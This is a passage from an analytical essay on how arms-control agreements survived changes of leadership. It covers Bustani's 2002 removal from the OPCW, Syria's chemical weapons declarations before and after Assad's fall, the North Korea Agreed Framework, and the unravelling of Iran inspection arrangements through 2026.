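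In a paper that March, the United States accused Bustani of offering OPCW inspectors for work in Iraq over members' objections, and of threatening punitive inspections of industrial sites in five countries that had complained to him. At a special session of the Conference on 21 April, the American representative, Donald Mahley, also said that Bustani had overspent in 2000, given the Council too little reliable financial information and refused to consult member states (*Statement for Special Conference of States Parties*, 2002).

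Mahley's most damaging evidence was a pair of documents dated 5 April. In one, sent to every member's foreign minister, Bustani warned that directors-general would come to depend on the whims of a few large contributors. In the other, sent only to Washington, he offered to appoint an American "freely chosen by the United States" as his deputy if the session could be avoided. Bustani did not mention the offer in his speech. The offer is hard to reconcile with his defence of the office's independence, although it also suggests how much pressure he was under.

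The OPCW did have financial trouble. In *Chemical Weapons* (2002), the GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found that the OPCW's budgets had never been based on accurate forecasts. The budgets included dues from 30 members that had not paid for at least two years, overestimated what states would reimburse for inspections of their weapons sites, and underestimated salaries. The OPCW ran a deficit of more than $2.8 million in 2000, and in 2001 it completed only 200 of 293 planned inspections.

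Bustani was only partly to blame for this. The United States itself owed $1.4 million of the roughly $2 million in overdue reimbursements, and leaving non-payers' dues out of the budget would have required the Conference's approval. The GAO had wanted to review the OPCW's management as a whole, but OPCW and State Department officials limited its access, so it could not test the broader charges against Bustani.

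### Bustani's answer and the question of Iraq

Bustani told the delegates that his real offence was treating all members alike. In his speech, which the Acronym Institute published in *Statements to CWC Special Session, April 21* (2002), he said that inspectors should have the same access in every country, and that he had refused to give one member copies of every inspection report. He had offered to submit to an independent inquiry, but his critics rejected the offer. He also defended his effort to bring Iraq into the convention as part of his duty to seek universal membership.

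If Iraq had joined, OPCW inspectors could have gone there while Washington was building a case for war on the claim that Iraq still had chemical weapons. Three years later, the retired American diplomat Avis Bohlen said in an Associated Press investigation published in the Sun Journal that this initiative had convinced her superior, John Bolton, that Bustani "had to go". She added that the idea of removing Bustani had not started with Bolton. Bolton had told the agency in 2003 that Iraq was irrelevant to Bustani's responsibilities.

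Bustani's own conduct had also made him enemies. In *US diplomatic might irks nations*, a Christian Science Monitor article, several OPCW officials and delegates described him as secretive and abrasive. Hart, Kuhlau and Simon (2003), reviewing the year in *Chemical and biological weapon developments and arms control*, could not tell whether any single act had set off the campaign, or why it began when it did. Iraq probably explains much of Washington's urgency, while the deficits and Bustani's manner help to explain why so few other governments defended him.

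### Two votes with different rules

The United States' no-confidence motion failed in the Executive Council in March, with 17 members in favour, 5 against and 18 abstaining. It needed two-thirds of all 41 members, or 28 votes. The United States then called the special session of the Conference, which dismissed Bustani with immediate effect on 22 April by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions.

The Conference needed a two-thirds majority only of members who voted yes or no. The motion passed with 87 per cent of those votes, cast by one-third of the OPCW's 145 members. Under the Council's rule, which requires two-thirds of all members, it would have needed 97 votes. If 18 of the 43 abstainers had voted against the motion, it would have failed. Abstaining let a government avoid offending Washington without openly supporting the dismissal, but in practice it helped the United States.

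Money probably influenced the vote. The United States paid 22 per cent of the OPCW's budget and had hinted that it would withhold the rest of its dues if Bustani stayed. Bustani told the delegates that 6 million euros of that year's American contribution, about a tenth of the budget, was still unpaid, and asked whether that was too high a price for independence.

### The tribunal's judgment

Bustani took the case to the International Labour Organization's Administrative Tribunal, a court that hears employment disputes for many international organisations. The OPCW argued that a director-general is not a staff member and that the Conference had made a political decision, which no court could review. The Tribunal rejected both arguments in *Judgment No. 2232*. It held that ending an international official's appointment early is an administrative decision, even if the reasons are political.

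In July 2003, the tribunal found that the Conference had followed the correct procedure in calling the session but had given an extremely vague reason, a "lack of confidence" in Bustani. Mahley had been no more specific after the vote, telling reporters that discussing the details would lead only to "trivia and the past", according to the Southeast Missourian (2002).

The tribunal's main concern was independence. A fixed term protects the head of an organisation from political pressure only if the appointing body cannot end it at will. The tribunal accepted that grave misconduct might justify dismissal, but only after the accused had a chance to present a defence before an independent and impartial body, which Bustani had not been given.

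The tribunal set the dismissal aside and ordered the OPCW to pay Bustani's salary up to May 2005, plus 50,000 euros for moral injury and 5,000 in costs. He had asked for a million euros for the injury but had not asked for his job back, and his successor had already held the post for a year, so the judgment did not change who ran the inspections. The OPCW's members shared the bill, so the dismissal cost the United States little more than its usual share of the budget. A future majority might think it reasonable to pay three years' salary to remove a director-general it disliked, although it would now know that a court would probably call the dismissal unlawful.

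### Inspections, money and members after the dismissal

Gee, the deputy Bustani had tried to remove, ran the OPCW for three months. In July 2002 the Conference appointed Rogelio Pfirter, an Argentine diplomat, by acclamation. The GAO's figures for 2001 and the OPCW's annual reports (OPCW 2003, 2004) show how inspections proceeded around the time of the dismissal.

| Year | Inspections planned | Inspections carried out | Share | Members at end of year |
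|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 293 | 200 | 68% | 145 |
| 2002 | 307 | 210 | 68% | 147 |
| 2003 | 319 | 286 | 90% | 158 |

The dismissal did not interrupt the most important work. Inspectors stayed at every operating chemical weapons destruction plant throughout 2002, as the convention required. The shortage of cash had reduced inspections before Bustani left and continued to do so for the rest of the year. In 2003 most of the remaining shortfall arose because fewer destruction plants were running than governments had forecast.

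The Conference raised the budget for 2003 by 10.7 per cent, to 68.5 million euros. This was the first increase in four years, according to an OPCW press release reproduced by the Acronym Institute. The United States also made a voluntary contribution of $2 million, and some members paid their arrears. It is hard to credit the recovery to better management, because the United States had threatened to withhold its dues and was now paying extra.

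Bustani had predicted before the vote that the large contributors would accept a budget increase of no more than 10 per cent, and that the OPCW would have to shrink whoever led it. He was nearly right about the budget, and Hart and colleagues found that some approved posts would remain vacant through 2003. But the OPCW carried out over a third more inspections in 2003 than in 2002.

The convention easily survived Bustani's removal by all four tests. The text stayed in force and gained members, access improved after a year, and the OPCW continued to report. The governments that had voted against the dismissal stayed in the organisation, so they evidently still accepted its work. However, the reporting test would miss any findings that a director-general had become too cautious to report.

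### Whether later directors-general were more cautious

Bustani told Mother Jones (2002) that American-led changes would turn the director-general into "a mere figurehead". Pfirter began more gently, calling for confidence and cooperation between the staff and member states in his first address to the Council (reproduced by the Acronym Institute). In October 2003 the US delegation told Washington that it had achieved all its main aims at that year's Conference, according to a diplomatic cable in Scoop's *Cablegate*.

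The OPCW's vocabulary changed as well. The United States had accused Bustani of playing down the OPCW's role in preventing the spread of chemical weapons. "Non-proliferation" began to appear regularly in OPCW documents under Pfirter and became standard under his successor, Ahmet Üzümcü of Turkey, according to IDSA's *Preparing For The 4th Review Conference Of The Chemical Weapons Convention*. Some members still regard the term as part of a Western agenda. Pfirter may have adopted it to please Washington. But after the September 2001 attacks, many governments worried about terrorists getting chemical weapons, so another director-general might have made the same change.

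Pfirter, Üzümcü and the next director-general, Fernando Arias of Spain, each served the maximum of eight years. The judgment may have protected them, or they may have avoided the kind of quarrels that led to Bustani's dismissal. The OPCW's best-known findings in those years were against Syria, an ally of Russia. These findings show that later directors-general would confront a government with powerful backing, but cannot settle whether those officials would confront the OPCW's largest contributor.

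### Syria's declaration under Assad

Syria joined the convention in 2013 to avoid American air strikes. That August, a chemical attack on Eastern Ghouta, near Damascus, had killed more than 1,000 people, according to US intelligence. President Bashar al-Assad's government denied responsibility, but under Russian and American pressure it agreed to give up its chemical weapons. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which an international operation coordinated by the OPCW destroyed.

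The inspectors could measure and destroy what Syria had declared, but they could not establish that it had declared everything. They found gaps and inconsistencies in the declaration, and Arab News recalled in *Syria says it has handed over 100,000 documents to chemical weapons watchdog* that in 2023 the OPCW still could not accept it as accurate and complete. Another member could have demanded a challenge inspection of a suspect site, but FDD pointed out that a government can refuse to let the inspectors in, which leaves members to take the matter to the United Nations.

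The OPCW also found that Syria had broken the convention after joining it, when its air force used the nerve agent sarin and chlorine gas against Syrians. In April 2021 the member states suspended Syria's right to vote and to hold office in the organisation. No member had received such a penalty before, but Syria still did not submit a complete declaration.

Replacing the director-general did not help either. Üzümcü held the post when Syria joined. Arias began his first term on 25 July 2018, according to the OPCW's *Director-General* page, and faced the same problem for more than six years.

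### A new government corrects the record

Treaties bind states, so when rebel forces overthrew Assad in December 2024, the new government inherited Syria's duties under the convention, along with a false declaration. Arias went to Damascus two months later and met the interim president, Ahmad al-Sharaa, and the foreign minister, Asaad al-Shaibani. The OPCW said the talks included an in-depth exchange of information, according to al-bab's *OPCW chief meets Syrian leader for chemical weapons talks* (2025).

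The OPCW's staff then drew up a plan for a full declaration. FDD (2025) reported that the teams they sent to Syria in March, April and June 2025 visited nine sites, took samples and learned of weapons or equipment that Assad's government had not disclosed. Arias asked for new declarations that July. In May 2026 the OPCW announced that inspectors had been shown dozens of undeclared chemical bombs and rockets, according to Hiru News' *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights*.

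In June Syria corrected its declaration, adding a production plant, two storage sites and munitions that the old government had concealed. On 9 July the Executive Council restored Syria's rights by consensus, according to *OPCW restores Syria's rights and privileges with broad international support* (Eyon, 2026), an article for Syria's state news agency. The Council also approved plans to destroy part of the newly declared stockpile at Al Qutayfah, north of Damascus. In August an OPCW team verified that Syria had destroyed 42 aerial bombs, the first chemical munitions destroyed there under verification since 2014.

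The Council's members waited nineteen months after Assad's fall to restore Syria's rights, and did so only after Syria had corrected its declaration. They worked with the new leaders at once, but did not give them the completely fresh start that McGillivray and Smith's model would predict.

By October the Syrian government said it had handed over more than 100,000 official documents and had 18 suspects in custody, including senior officers. The number of documents is a poor measure of how many questions they answer. Shaibani acknowledged that landmines and damaged sites were slowing the work, and that Assad's officials had hidden or destroyed records. The full size of the old programme remained unknown.

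Sabrina Dallafior, a Swiss diplomat, had succeeded Arias in July, at the end of his second term. She visited Damascus in October and said the most urgent task was to assess the sites that posed the greatest risk of weapons spreading, according to Hindustan Times' *Watchdog chief says urgent to find remaining Assad-era chemical weapons*. Ibrahim (2026), also writing for the state agency, reported in *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime* that she praised Syria's cooperation again on 24 November.

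The order of events makes it fairly clear that the fall of Assad's government changed the inspectors' access. Arias was director-general both during the deadlock under Assad and during the first nineteen months of cooperation, which continued after Dallafior replaced him.

But this agreement was unusually easy to inherit, because the new leaders had every reason to expose the crimes of the man they had overthrown and wanted evidence for trials. Syria's UN envoy, Ibrahim Olabi, told the Security Council that destroying the weapons would also keep them out of the wrong hands, The Times of Israel reported in *Syria has started destroying Assad-era chemical weapon materials, UN envoy says*. A successor who wanted to keep a secret arsenal would have had reason to look for loopholes in the convention.

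The convention stayed in force for Syria under both governments, so it passes the first test. Inspectors had too little access under Assad to determine what he had hidden, but under his successors they reached sites he had never declared. The OPCW reported unwelcome findings about Assad's government and favourable ones about the next. Acceptance changed most. Assad's government had rejected the accusations against it, whereas the new government corrected Syria's declaration, and in September 2026 the United States, Russia and China all welcomed the progress.

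### How the OPCW's rules help continuity

The verification annex probably helped both times. In 2002, inspectors and governments could follow its rules while the director-general's post was in dispute. That October, less than three months after Pfirter took over, the Conference was dealing with Russia's request for more time to destroy its weapons. In 2025, Syria's new leaders did not have to negotiate a new agreement, since the convention already required a full declaration, a destruction plan and verification.

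Fixed terms make an ordinary succession easier to plan. Eleven candidates competed to succeed Arias, and the Executive Council settled on one in autumn 2025, according to *110th Executive Council under German chairmanship* (2025), by Germany's Permanent Representation to the OPCW. The Conference appointed Dallafior that November, eight months before the post fell vacant. In her acceptance statement, quoted in the Arms Control Association's *OPCW names new director general* (2026), she called investigating all credible allegations of chemical weapons use "non-negotiable". The handover was much smoother than in 2002, when a deputy had to step in overnight.

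OPCW members owe assessed dues under a fixed scale, so the organisation does not have to raise its whole budget from donors. The dues did not protect Bustani, because the United States owed such a large share and could withhold it. Capping each member's share at, say, 10 per cent would weaken that threat, but poorer members would have to pay more.

The OPCW also limits how long its staff can serve. Its founders set a maximum of seven years to keep down the number of career employees, but the rule had no agreed starting date until 2003, when the Conference told Pfirter to begin applying it. According to the GAO, staff had three-year contracts, renewable one year at a time. Short contracts prevent a permanent bureaucracy from forming, but they could also make it easy for a new director-general to drop inspectors whose findings were inconvenient.

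No study appears to have measured how much expertise the OPCW has lost because of the rule, but turnover can be roughly estimated. In 2002 the organisation had 507 authorised posts, of which about 60 per cent, or roughly 300, were connected with inspections. If everyone in those posts stayed for the full seven years, about 43 people would leave each year, and the average employee would have three and a half years' experience. With a ten-year limit, about 30 would leave each year. Some people leave early, so turnover under either limit would be higher.

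The seven-year limit on service could weaken verification in Syria. An inspector who joined in 2013 to check Assad's declaration would have reached the limit in 2020, unless the OPCW made an exception. The notes and samples stayed in The Hague, but by the time Syrian officials began handing over documents in 2025, most of the inspectors who had questioned Assad's officials in the first years would already have left.

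## North Korea 1994 and Iran 2015: two deals that ended after a change of US president

The Chemical Weapons Convention legally bound Syria's new government, but two of the best-known nuclear deals between the United States and its adversaries had no such force. President Clinton's administration concluded the Agreed Framework with North Korea in 1994, and President Obama's concluded the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA) with Iran and five other powers in 2015. Each time, American participation ended within two years of a president from the other party taking office. North Korea was secretly working on uranium enrichment when its deal collapsed, whereas the IAEA was reporting that Iran had kept to its limits. Comparing the two deals helps separate the effect of a new president from the effect of cheating.

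### Fuel oil for a plutonium freeze

In 1985 North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in which most states renounce nuclear weapons, and in 1992 it admitted IAEA inspectors. Their samples suggested that North Korea had separated more plutonium, a nuclear bomb material, than it had declared. When the agency asked to inspect two waste sites in 1993, North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT, then suspended its withdrawal one day before it took effect. In spring 1994 it unloaded about 8,000 spent fuel rods from its reactor at Yongbyon. The rods held roughly 25 to 30 kilograms of plutonium, enough for about five bombs, and the Clinton administration considered bombing the site.

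In June 1994 Jimmy Carter, by then a private citizen, flew to Pyongyang and persuaded Kim Il Sung, North Korea's founder, to negotiate. Kim died on 8 July, the day the talks opened in Geneva. They resumed in August under his son, Kim Jong Il, and on 21 October Robert Gallucci, a US diplomat, and Kang Sok-ju, North Korea's first vice foreign minister, signed the Agreed Framework. The negotiations therefore continued through a change of leader, although a son inheriting his father's regime is about the easiest kind of succession for an agreement to survive.

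North Korea promised to shut down the Yongbyon reactor and the plant that separated plutonium, stop building two larger reactors and leave the fuel rods in storage. IAEA inspectors would monitor the freeze. In return, the United States would organise a consortium to build two light-water reactors, a type less suited to making bombs, by a target date of 2003. It would also arrange deliveries of 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year until the first reactor was running.

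The order of the steps limited what inspectors could learn. North Korea did not have to answer the old questions about its plutonium until much of the reactor project was complete, just before the key nuclear parts arrived. So for years, inspectors could confirm that the known plants were idle but had few ways to look for unknown ones.

Clinton did not send the Agreed Framework to the Senate, and the State Department treated it as a political commitment. Instead, he gave Kim Jong Il a letter pledging to use "the full powers of my office" to get the reactors built. The pledge covered only Clinton's own use of the presidency. Eighteen days after the signing, Republicans won both houses of Congress. Many of them thought the deal rewarded blackmail, and money for the fuel oil often arrived late.

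### A new administration and a hidden enrichment programme

When George W. Bush became president in January 2001, the freeze had held for six years and inspectors were still at Yongbyon. The reactors were far behind schedule, and the consortium did not pour the first concrete until August 2002. In March 2001 the secretary of state, Colin Powell, said the administration would pick up where Clinton had left off. The next day Bush publicly expressed distrust of North Korea. After a review he offered talks on a longer list of subjects, including missiles and conventional forces. In January 2002 he placed North Korea in an "axis of evil" with Iran and Iraq, and that spring he declined to certify that it was complying, though he let the oil shipments continue.

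Over the following months, US intelligence agencies concluded that North Korea was buying parts for a large enrichment plant. James Kelly, an assistant secretary of state, confronted officials in Pyongyang with this in October 2002. The American delegation understood Kang Sok-ju to admit it, but North Korea later denied that he had. Kang had negotiated and signed the 1994 deal, while Gallucci, his US counterpart, had left government years earlier.

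In November the consortium suspended the fuel oil shipments. North Korea responded in December by cutting the IAEA's seals, disabling its cameras and ordering out its inspectors, the last of whom had left by New Year. On 10 January 2003 it announced its withdrawal from the NPT. It then separated the plutonium from the stored rods, and in October 2006 it tested a nuclear bomb.

### Weighing the cheating against the hostility

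North Korea began its enrichment work before Bush took office, so his hostility cannot have caused it to start. A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani engineer whose smuggling network also supplied Iran, sold North Korea centrifuges in the late 1990s, when its relations with Washington were improving. The Agreed Framework did not mention enrichment, but it committed North Korea to carrying out a 1992 declaration with South Korea in which both had renounced enrichment plants. In 2010, North Korea showed visiting American scientists a hall with about 2,000 centrifuges, which ended any doubt that it wanted an enrichment plant.

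Clinton's administration had also seen signs that North Korea was seeking to enrich uranium. In March 2000 Clinton waived a requirement to certify to Congress that it was not, and kept the freeze in place. Some of Bush's officials wanted the deal to end. John Bolton, then responsible for arms control at the State Department, later wrote that the intelligence was the hammer he had been looking for to shatter the Agreed Framework. The evidence was also weaker than it seemed in 2002. Khan had sent about two dozen centrifuges, and a weapons plant needs thousands. In 2007 a senior intelligence official expressed only moderate confidence that North Korea had a production-scale programme.

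How reasonable it was to stop the oil shipments depends partly on how close the enrichment plant was to working. The CIA estimated in late 2002 that the plant might produce enough uranium for two bombs a year from about the middle of the decade. If so, it would have taken two and a half years of operation to match the five bombs' worth of plutonium in the rods, and the freeze was losing value. But ending the freeze did not stop enrichment. The United States lost its hold on the plutonium in a dispute over enriched uranium that, as far as anyone knew, North Korea had not yet produced.

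North Korea's cheating would probably have caused a crisis under any president. But a president who valued the freeze might have kept paying for it while bargaining over enrichment, as Clinton had done when the evidence of cheating was weaker. The change of administration therefore largely explains why the inspectors were gone three months after the confrontation.

### What Iran accepted in 2015

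Negotiators for Iran, the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia, China and the European Union finished the JCPOA in July 2015. John Kerry, the US secretary of state, and Mohammad Javad Zarif, Iran's foreign minister, led the two most important teams. It ran to 159 pages with its annexes, and its main terms were specific:

| Subject | What Iran accepted | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| Enrichment level | No more than 3.67 per cent uranium-235 | 15 years |
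| Stock of enriched uranium | 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride, the gas used in centrifuges, or its equivalent | 15 years |
| Natanz | 5,060 working centrifuges, all of the oldest type; daily access for inspectors | 10 years for the centrifuges, 15 for the access |
| Fordow, an underground plant | No enrichment | 15 years |
| Centrifuge manufacture | IAEA surveillance of rotor production | 20 years |
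| Uranium ore concentrate | IAEA monitoring | 25 years |

The deal let Iran keep about 203 kilograms of uranium enriched to 3.67 per cent. That amount contains roughly 7.4 kilograms of uranium-235, less than a third of the 25 kilograms the IAEA treats as enough for a possible bomb. The Obama administration estimated that under the deal Iran would need at least a year to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, compared with two or three months before it.

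Iran also resumed applying the additional protocol. If it refused inspectors entry somewhere, Iran and the inspectors had 14 days to settle the matter. A joint commission of the eight parties then had 7 days to decide, and Iran had 3 days to comply, for a total of 24 days. Five votes out of eight were enough, so the United States, the three European governments and the European Union could insist on a visit even if Iran, Russia and China objected. Critics thought 24 days gave Iran enough time to clean up a small workshop, although traces of uranium are hard to remove completely.

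### American withdrawal despite Iranian compliance

The limits took effect in January 2016. The IAEA found in its quarterly reports that Iran was keeping to them, except twice that year, when its stock of heavy water, which some reactors use, slightly exceeded 130 tonnes. Iran shipped out the excess. President Trump, who had campaigned against the deal, took office in January 2017, and his administration twice certified to Congress that year that Iran was complying.

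Trump withdrew the United States on 8 May 2018, after Bolton had become his national security adviser. His main complaints were that the limits would expire, that the deal did not cover missiles or Iran's support for armed groups, and that inspectors did not have immediate access to every site. These were objections to the terms Obama had agreed, so favourable reports from the International Atomic Energy Agency could not have answered them. Iran's compliance with those terms was largely undisputed. The Arms Control Association's *Assessing the Islamabad MOU and the U.S.-Iran Nuclear Negotiations* (2026) treats the withdrawal as a warning against abandoning an effective agreement with no workable alternative. Someone who thought the expiry dates were a fatal flaw could reply that waiting would only have made Iran stronger.

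A new president was therefore enough to end American participation, even though Iran had not seriously violated the deal. This makes it more plausible that Bush's attitude mattered in 2002, though North Korea did cheat.

### Whether a treaty would have lasted longer

Obama never submitted the JCPOA to the Senate as a treaty because he would have lost. Kerry told a House committee in July 2015 that getting a treaty through the Senate had become physically impossible. In September, 58 senators voted to move towards rejecting the deal, which left at most 42 supporters, and a treaty needed 67 if every senator voted. Existing law also let the president waive most of the sanctions himself, so he could carry out the American side without a treaty. Forty-seven Republican senators had already warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next president could revoke such a deal with the stroke of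 a pen.

Schumacher's argument that leaving a treaty is politically harder for a president than leaving other agreements is somewhat persuasive in the case of the Iran deal. Obama would have needed more than twenty Republicans to reach the 67 Senate votes needed to approve a treaty, and a Republican successor who wanted to leave it would have had to go against members of his own party who had voted for it. But winning those votes would have required different terms, which Iran might not have accepted.

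However, both presidents who ended these deals also left arms treaties that the Senate had approved almost unanimously. Bush left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, approved by 88 votes to 2, in June 2002, a few months before the Agreed Framework collapsed. Trump left the INF Treaty, approved by 93 to 5, in 2019. Each treaty required six months' notice of withdrawal. A similar clause would have delayed Trump very little in 2018, because his administration gave companies up to 180 days to end their business with Iran before the last sanctions returned.

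Treaty status would probably have made the JCPOA somewhat more durable, mainly by forcing Obama to build Republican support first. But his only realistic alternative to a political commitment was no deal.

### How inspectors lost access between 2018 and 2025

Iran stayed within the limits for a year after the American withdrawal, hoping that European trade would make up for the sanctions. From May 2019 it began exceeding them step by step. It enriched to 20 per cent in January 2021 and to 60 per cent that April. Inspectors watched much of this happen, and kept nearly all their rights for almost three years after the United States had left. They lost them in stages:

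| Date | What inspectors lost | What had just happened |
|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | Visits under the additional protocol, and sight of recordings from their cameras | Assassins had killed Iran's leading nuclear scientist, and parliament had passed a law in response |
| June 2022 | 27 cameras | The IAEA's Board had criticised Iran |
| June 2025 | Entry to the bombed sites | Israel and the United States had attacked |
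| November 2025 | A plan for their return, agreed in Cairo that September | UN sanctions had come back, and the Board had criticised Iran again |

Only the first of these losses came directly after a change of president, a month after Joe Biden, who wanted to restore the deal, had replaced Trump. In McGillivray and Smith's model, Iran should have given Biden a fresh start because the leader who broke the bargain was gone. Iran did negotiate with him, but it demanded a guarantee that a later president would not withdraw again, which no American president could give. In August 2021 Ebrahim Raisi, a hardliner, succeeded Hassan Rouhani as Iran's president and brought in new negotiators. The two sides came close to an agreement in 2022 but never concluded one. Once a country has seen a successor abandon a deal, it may place less trust in promises from every president who will face another election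 or a term limit.

UN sanctions returned through a mechanism that the 2015 negotiators had designed to survive political change. If a party to the deal complained of serious non-compliance, the old sanctions would come back after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so neither Russia nor China could protect Iran. The Trump administration tried to use the mechanism in 2020, but most of the Council replied that the United States had given up its right to do so by leaving the deal. Britain, France and Germany triggered it on 28 August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later. Russia and China refused to recognise their return.

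By then Israel and the United States had bombed Iran's main nuclear sites in a twelve-day war in June, and Iran's parliament had suspended cooperation with the IAEA. The Cairo plan was meant to restore that cooperation. According to World Nuclear News' *Iran, IAEA agree to resume cooperation*, it would have opened the way to inspections under Iran's new internal procedures, without changing the safeguards agreement. When Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, announced the plan, he ruled out immediate visits. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Grossi Confirms Deal for Access to Iranian Facilities* reported him as saying that only the Bushehr power plant remained open under current approvals. Iran declared the arrangement over after the sanctions returned and the Board passed another resolution in November.

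### The war of 2026 and a new supreme leader

Iran and the United States were negotiating again when the United States and Israel attacked on 28 February 2026. The first strikes killed Ali Khamenei, who as supreme leader had had the final say on nuclear policy since 1989. His son Mojtaba succeeded him. The succession changed little about inspections, because Iran had already closed the bombed sites to inspectors eight months earlier and Mojtaba kept them closed.

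Pakistan helped to arrange a ceasefire in April and then mediated the Islamabad memorandum of understanding. Trump signed it at Versailles and Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, signed it in Tehran on 17 June (Davenport 2026, *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks*). Mojtaba Khamenei said he had permitted it despite holding a "different view" of what it should contain, so he could take credit if it worked and disown it if it failed.

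According to CBS News' *Read the 14 points of the agreement between Iran and the U.S* (2026), US officials dictated the text of the 14-point agreement to reporters by telephone, and Iran had not published its own version. The agreement declared a permanent end to the fighting and gave the two governments 60 days, extendable by mutual consent, to negotiate a final deal. The United States had to start lifting its naval blockade immediately and permit Iranian oil sales. Iran reaffirmed that it would not acquire nuclear weapons and agreed to keep its nuclear programme as it was.

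### The argument over what the memorandum promised

Only paragraph 8 of the US-Iran memorandum gives the IAEA a role. In the wording published in Geo News' *Text of US-Iran memorandum of understanding released by US* (2026), the two governments would decide what happens to Iran's enriched uranium through a mechanism still to be agreed. At a minimum, Iran would dilute it on site "under the supervision of the IAEA". The paragraph names no sites and sets no date for inspectors to arrive, and its provisions would still have to be confirmed in the final deal.

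Within days the signatories were describing the deal differently. After the first talks in Switzerland, Vice President JD Vance announced that inspectors would return, perhaps that day, according to The New Republic's *Vance Claims Nuclear Victory in Iran Deal*. Trump wrote that he had lifted the blockade because Iran had agreed to open its nuclear facilities. JNS's *Talks would have ended if Iran hadn’t agreed to nuclear inspections* reported that Esmail Baghaei, Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, replied that Iran had no plans for visits to the damaged sites. Trump's account fits the text poorly, since paragraph 4 required him to begin lifting the blockade when the deal was signed, whether or not Iran had admitted any inspectors.

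Grossi argued that supervision was impossible without inspection and said, "This is going to happen" (Los Angeles Times, *Dispute over nuclear inspections shows how U.S. and Iran are negotiating*). Kazem Gharibabadi, an Iranian deputy foreign minister, answered that such matters would be decided only in a final agreement, after the other side had acted to end sanctions. Both were right, because inspectors would have to come if Iran carried out paragraph 8, but nothing in the paragraph obliged Iran to admit them yet.

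There may also have been a private understanding. The New Republic mentions a report that Steve Witkoff, Trump's envoy, told members of Congress that Iran had drafted a letter inviting Grossi to bring inspectors. If the letter existed, it was left out of the published text, and Iran was free to ignore it.

The dispute obscured the fact that Iran's safeguards agreement already required it to let inspectors verify its uranium, with or without a memorandum. The United States made it easier for Iran to treat this obligation as a concession it could still trade by including supervision of the uranium in a bargain over sanctions.

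The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a research institute in Washington, concludes from almost 25 years of diplomacy with Iran that vague agreements fail and precise ones do better, even when they are more permissive. The JCPOA supports this during implementation, since inspectors and Iranian officials rarely had to argue about what its numerical limits meant. But its precision did not stop a US president who disliked those limits from withdrawing.

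### Sixty days without a final deal

The ceasefire broke down within two weeks. The United States blamed Iran for drone attacks on two ships in the Strait of Hormuz and retaliated. Ambiguity contributed to this breakdown too. Boxerman reports in *US and Iran blow through deadline to agree to a broad deal* that Iranian officials relied on loose wording in the memorandum to claim that ships were passing through the strait without the required permission. US forces reimposed the blockade on 14 July, and the administration cancelled the oil waivers.

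Accounts differ on whether the promised talks ever took place. Davenport describes two rounds, in Lucerne on 21 and 22 June and in Doha on 30 June and 1 July. MercoPress' *The Washington-Tehran memorandum expires without talks ever having opened* (2026) quotes Baghaei as saying that Iran had not entered into any negotiations. Both can be true because paragraph 13 allowed negotiations on the final deal to start only once the parties had begun, and continued, to carry out the clauses on the ceasefire, the blockade, shipping, oil and frozen funds. The delegations met to discuss how to carry out the memorandum, and by Iran's account they never began negotiating the final deal.

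The deadline passed on 17 August without an extension. Trump had said in July that he thought the agreement was over, and The Indian Express' *The Iran-US MoU ends today* (2026) cites an analysis that found violations of nearly all the agreement's 14 points. Only the negotiating period had run out, since the ceasefire and Iran's renunciation of nuclear weapons had no expiry date, but by then neither government was treating the rest as binding.

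No important office changed hands between June and August, as Trump, Pezeshkian, Mojtaba Khamenei and Grossi all kept their posts. Turnover after the signing therefore played no part in the quickest failure of the three agreements. Turnover before the signing may have mattered, because Iran was again dealing with Trump, who had abandoned its previous deal and whose forces had attacked it during talks only months earlier.

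### Access in December 2026

Inspectors can reach less of Iran's programme now than they could before the memorandum. In June, FDD (2026), which favours pressure on Iran, noted that they had been limited to two undamaged complexes, one at Bushehr and one in Tehran with four facilities, including a research reactor. In November, Grossi told the Board that the only inspections in the past quarter had been at Bushehr (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*).

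According to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*, the agency believes that one site still holds more than 200 of the roughly 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent that Iran had before the attacks of June 2025. The agency has had no way to check. On 13 November Grossi reported regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to tunnels in Isfahan where Iran probably keeps much of this uranium. He also asked for design details of an enrichment plant in the same complex. According to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026), inspectors were due to make their first visit to that plant on the day Israel attacked in 2025. The traffic might mean that Iran is moving uranium towards the plant, or it might be routine, and a visit of a few hours would do much to establish which.

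Iranian officials have given different conditions for access. In mid-November, Gharibabadi said in an interview carried by La Nouvelle Tribune (*Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA*, 2026) that there would be no access until the war had ended for good and Iran's demands had been met. He also suggested that the agency probably wanted to find out how well American weapons had worked. Two weeks later, Mohammad Eslami, who heads Iran's atomic energy organisation, said the agency must first condemn the attacks, according to Savage Minds' *Iran’s Nuclear Standoff*. Iran's envoy in Vienna, Reza Najafi, has said that Iran never suspended its safeguards obligations but cannot perform them while under attack, as the Los Angeles Times reported in September.

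Najafi's argument has some force. Inspectors' reports give the locations of sites that two governments have bombed, and few states would welcome inspectors to a tunnel that might soon be attacked. The argument would be more persuasive if Iran had supplied what it could send safely, such as a written account of where the uranium is. In June the Board told Iran to declare its remaining stocks. In November Grossi said Iran had given the agency no information about its declared material and plants apart from Bushehr, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *غروسي يستبعد تأكيد سلمية «النووي الإيراني» في غياب المفتشين*.

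The negotiators are now changing too. On 12 November Trump told Vance to turn his attention to crime and corruption in American cities. Mohsen Rezaei, who heads Iran's Supreme National Security Council, has become more prominent, and American officials are unsure whether Mohammad Qalibaf, who negotiated the memorandum, still leads Iran's team. On 1 December a Qatari official said mediators were still in touch with both sides, according to The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026). If talks resume, new negotiators would inherit a dispute over paragraph 8 that their predecessors never settled.

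### The four tests

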